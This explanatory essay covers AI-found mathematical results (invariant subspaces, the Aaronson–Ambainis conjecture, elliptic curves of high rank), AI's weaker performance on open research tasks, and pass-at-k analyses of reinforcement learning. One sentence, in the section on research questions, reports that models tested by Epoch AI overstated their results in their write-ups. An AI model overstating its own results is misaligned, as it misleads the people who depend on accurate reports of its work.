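Claude did not start from nothing. Nine days before finding the proof, it read a construction from an October result by OpenAI about *hyperinvariant* subspaces, which are those that every operator commuting with the original one also preserves. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem. Both constructions use blocks, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras locates the difference in how they keep the blocks apart. OpenAI used projections P that commute with the operator T. If x is in the range of P, then Px = x, so

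Tx = TPx = PTx,

which is again in the range of P. The range is therefore an invariant subspace, and the harder problem needed something else. Claude coupled copies of the same block through small perturbations. This was a new step, but it started from an idea only a month old, which Claude had met while working on the problem and not in training.

Anthropic also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones. The remaining risk is that the formal statement might differ from the intended one. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) addressed this by expanding the definitions, which confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert space. The auditors also ran the proof through three separate checkers. When they deleted the word "closed"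 from the statement, which makes it false, Lean rejected the proof. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a step-by-step explanation for human readers.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

The next case, which drew on a much wider literature, concerns how many bits of a long string a computer must read to answer a yes-or-no question about it. A quantum computer can spread each read over many positions at once, so it can need exponentially fewer reads on strings with a rare pattern, such as a repeating one. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that no such exponential reduction is possible on most random strings.

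They reduced this to a statement about polynomials. After T looks, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree d at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, gives a small example:

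f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f only when x₂ is 1, and vice versa, so each has an influence of 0.02. Reading x₄ first reveals whether f is between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9. If every polynomial of this kind that is not almost constant has a fairly influential bit, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential bit and soon estimate the quantum computer's answer.

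The conjecture was that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d is its degree. Earlier general bounds shrank exponentially with the degree. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a bound proportional to v^(5/2)/d⁶. Doubling the degree from 20 to 40 divides this bound by 64, whereas it divided the older bounds by some power of a million.

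The proof relies on *fractional certificates*. A certificate for an input gives each bit a weight, so that changing any group of bits changes the polynomial's value by at most the group's total weight. Other researchers had already shown that bounded polynomials of degree d have certificates whose total weight is at most proportional to d². The proof adds an inequality showing that if certificates have small total weight, some bit must be influential. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition for specialists, that to their knowledge even the simpler version of this inequality, for ordinary certificates, was new.

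A known inequality covered the worst case, where the bound depends on the largest certificate, but this wasn't enough. The proof turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no function by testing whether its value exceeds a threshold, and inputs close to the threshold need very large certificates. An inequality about averages still works because few inputs are that close. Lovett and Zhang had proposed a plan in 2023 that also used certificates, but its main step was a conjecture to which Blanc and colleagues describe a counterexample. The proof therefore used much of the earlier human work but could not follow that plan to the end.

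Turturean set the problem and built the software, which ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model. Some instances searched for existing ideas, while others proposed new ones, tested combinations or supervised the rest. The system had a complete proof on the third day. The proof passed verification in Lean, and Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models to help them understand it. They told PSI that everything comes together "in a rather magical way". In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks humans would very likely have found a proof given some more years. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) appeared in the same month and proves the conjecture by a different route.

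### Elliptic curves of high rank

Some new results need no new idea. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and number theorists look for its rational solutions, in which x and y are fractions. One solution is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another solution, (1.29, 0.383), and repeating such steps produces infinitely many. The *rank* is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions, apart from at most finitely many. This curve has rank 1.

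Curves of high rank are very rare. In 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 by slicing a particular surface, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that Claude took only days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, people using AI have since searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32.

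The records are easy to check. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page kept by the number theorist Andrej Dujella, lists one of the curves and 32 points on it. Anyone can substitute the points into the equation to confirm that they lie on the curve, and a determinant called the regulator is non-zero only if they are independent. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives a regulator of about 5.5 × 10³⁹ for one rank-31 curve. The points prove only a lower bound on the rank, so the records are stated as "at least".

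No training document contained these curves, but the search used Elkies's technique, and Dujella stresses that a human built the geometric object it relies on two decades ago. Samuel Li, an engineer who looks for curves in his spare time, has found several other surfaces that work about as well. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler, who helped to find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks answering that question will take a new idea, and his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one.

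### Unexpected answers and unfamiliar methods

In the invariant subspace case, the recent claimed solutions all gave the wrong answer, so a system that followed them would have been wrong too. Matrix multiplication is similar. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows like n^ω, and for decades nobody knew ω. The school method gives 3, and Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the value was 2. OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.76, rather than the roughly 4 those colleagues expected.

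A proof can also use an unfamiliar method. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages sent on the night of the release by Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the two that specialists would expect. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist. These were her first impressions, but she was well placed to recognise a standard construction.

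Most human proofs also combine known tools with a new step, so calling these results recombination does little to distinguish them from human work. They bear on the averaging description because the tools had to be combined correctly. Averaging the published attempts at the Hilbert space problem would not have produced an operator without invariant subspaces.

### Research questions without a proof to check

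AI systems have done much worse when asked to find a new method in machine learning. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included the method, so the test measured something closer to recall for them.

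In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. Because unpublished papers can't be in the training data, the design avoids the problem with Epoch AI's newer models. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers name creativity and judgment as weak points and suggest that more targeted training and better supporting software might improve them.

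The contrast with mathematics is real, but I would not put much weight on its size. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues fixed their tasks in advance and reported the failures. Mathematical announcements are mostly of successes, and nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the systems tried. Aaronson had assumed that OpenAI tried his conjecture, so he was surprised that it was missing from the October release. The models also differed, since unreleased ones found the two proofs and Epoch AI tested older, publicly available ones.

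The cost of checking an idea probably explains part of the gap. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. If each test is a $50 training run, finding one that works costs $50,000 on average. If a computer can check each idea for a cent, it costs $10. A training experiment, especially a small one, can also give a misleading result, whereas a proof checker doesn't accept an invalid proof by chance. This can't be the whole explanation, since Epoch AI's models could measure how well their methods worked. They still had to decide which few experiments were worth running, which a checker can't do.

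### Rare answers and repeated attempts

Once checking is cheap, a model's typical answer matters less than whether a correct one turns up at all. Researchers measure this with *pass-at-k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass-at-k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice, they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of these:

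pass-at-k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. They then average over the problems in a test.

An answer with a probability of 0.001 rarely appears in ordinary use, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. A conditional distribution can therefore contain solutions that differ from both its mean and its mode, and a checker can identify them among many samples. Majority voting, which let the chess models beat the players they imitated, can't find these rare solutions because it selects the most common answer.

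Repeated sampling also has limits. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each right with probability ½. A whole proof is then correct about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If the system can check each step before going on, it needs two attempts per step on average, or about 200 in total. Research rarely allows such clean intermediate checks, although a system can test a lemma on small cases or have another instance look for errors.

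### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The mathematical systems were not base models sampling text. They all came from companies that combine pretraining with reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, and Turturean's system added an elaborate search. Any of these methods could be responsible for a new theorem. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much Physical Superintelligence's software contributed compared with the model inside it.

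Pass-at-k can be used to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the base model's existing abilities, at least in smaller models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared open base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models overtook them and solved problems that the trained versions missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce and narrowed the range of solutions they could find, but that training on a stronger model's solutions could widen that range.

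A made-up example shows how the lines can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test with probability 0.05. Training raises this probability to 0.9 on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the others.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

Most users would want the post-trained model, but someone with a reliable checker and time for a hundred attempts would do better with the base model. The post-trained model's disadvantage over many attempts is related to the narrowing that post-training causes in stories and jokes, but here a test can measure the harm.

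One reply to Yue and colleagues' result is that the base models may sometimes have guessed the right answer. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. Guessing is unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' result, since they also found the pattern in programming, where a lucky guess seldom passes the tests.

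Others argued that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. It solved some tasks that its base model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most on tasks where the base model had been weakest. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in succession. The model could then handle longer chains of functions than it had trained on.

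This could happen when a problem needs two skills. Suppose the base model applies each skill correctly once in a thousand attempts, so it solves the problem once in a million. Training on that problem would rarely get started, since 256 attempts would include a success only 0.03% of the time. But the model would succeed more often on easier problems that need just one of the skills, and it could learn from those successes. If that training raises its success rate on each skill to 90%, it will solve the combined problem 81% of the time, although it had probably never solved it before.

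The claim that an ability was "already in the base model" only means something with a limit on attempts. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually produce any proof, as would a random number generator. The two sides disagree partly because they assume different limits. An increase in the success rate from one in twenty to nine in ten looks like better selection, but an increase from one in a million to four in five is, for practical purposes, a new ability.

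Work from 2026 has not settled where real training falls between these. Karan and Du achieved gains from sampling alone, which suggests that much of the usual improvement from reinforcement learning needs no new ability. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model changed its accuracy on school mathematics only slightly. These were small models, though, and the systems that proved the new theorems may have been trained with far more reinforcement learning.

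### No ceiling at typical human output

A faithful model of human text would usually produce a flawed proof of a famous open conjecture, as people did for these problems. Cowen and Gallardo withdrew their proof about invariant subspaces, Enflo's preprint reached the wrong conclusion, and a 2019 attempt at the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was withdrawn. The AI systems produced correct proofs. On these problems they did better than both the typical human attempt and the best published one, so neither is a general ceiling on their performance.

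This doesn't contradict the theorem that a model sampling from a mixture of experts can't beat the best of them. The theorem limits the average score of a single, unselected sample. That limit doesn't apply to a system that makes many attempts and keeps those that pass a check, even if each attempt comes from a faithful model of human text. The proofs also don't refute Domingos's formula, which describes how training produced a network's outputs but doesn't limit how good they can be.

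It is still unknown how far the conditional distribution learned in pretraining could have gone by itself. A direct test would give a base model and its reinforcement-trained version the same software, papers and proof checker, and count how many attempts each needs to find the proof. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the comparison would need some care. Only Anthropic could grant access to the models involved in the Aaronson–Ambainis proof and the invariant subspace counterexample.
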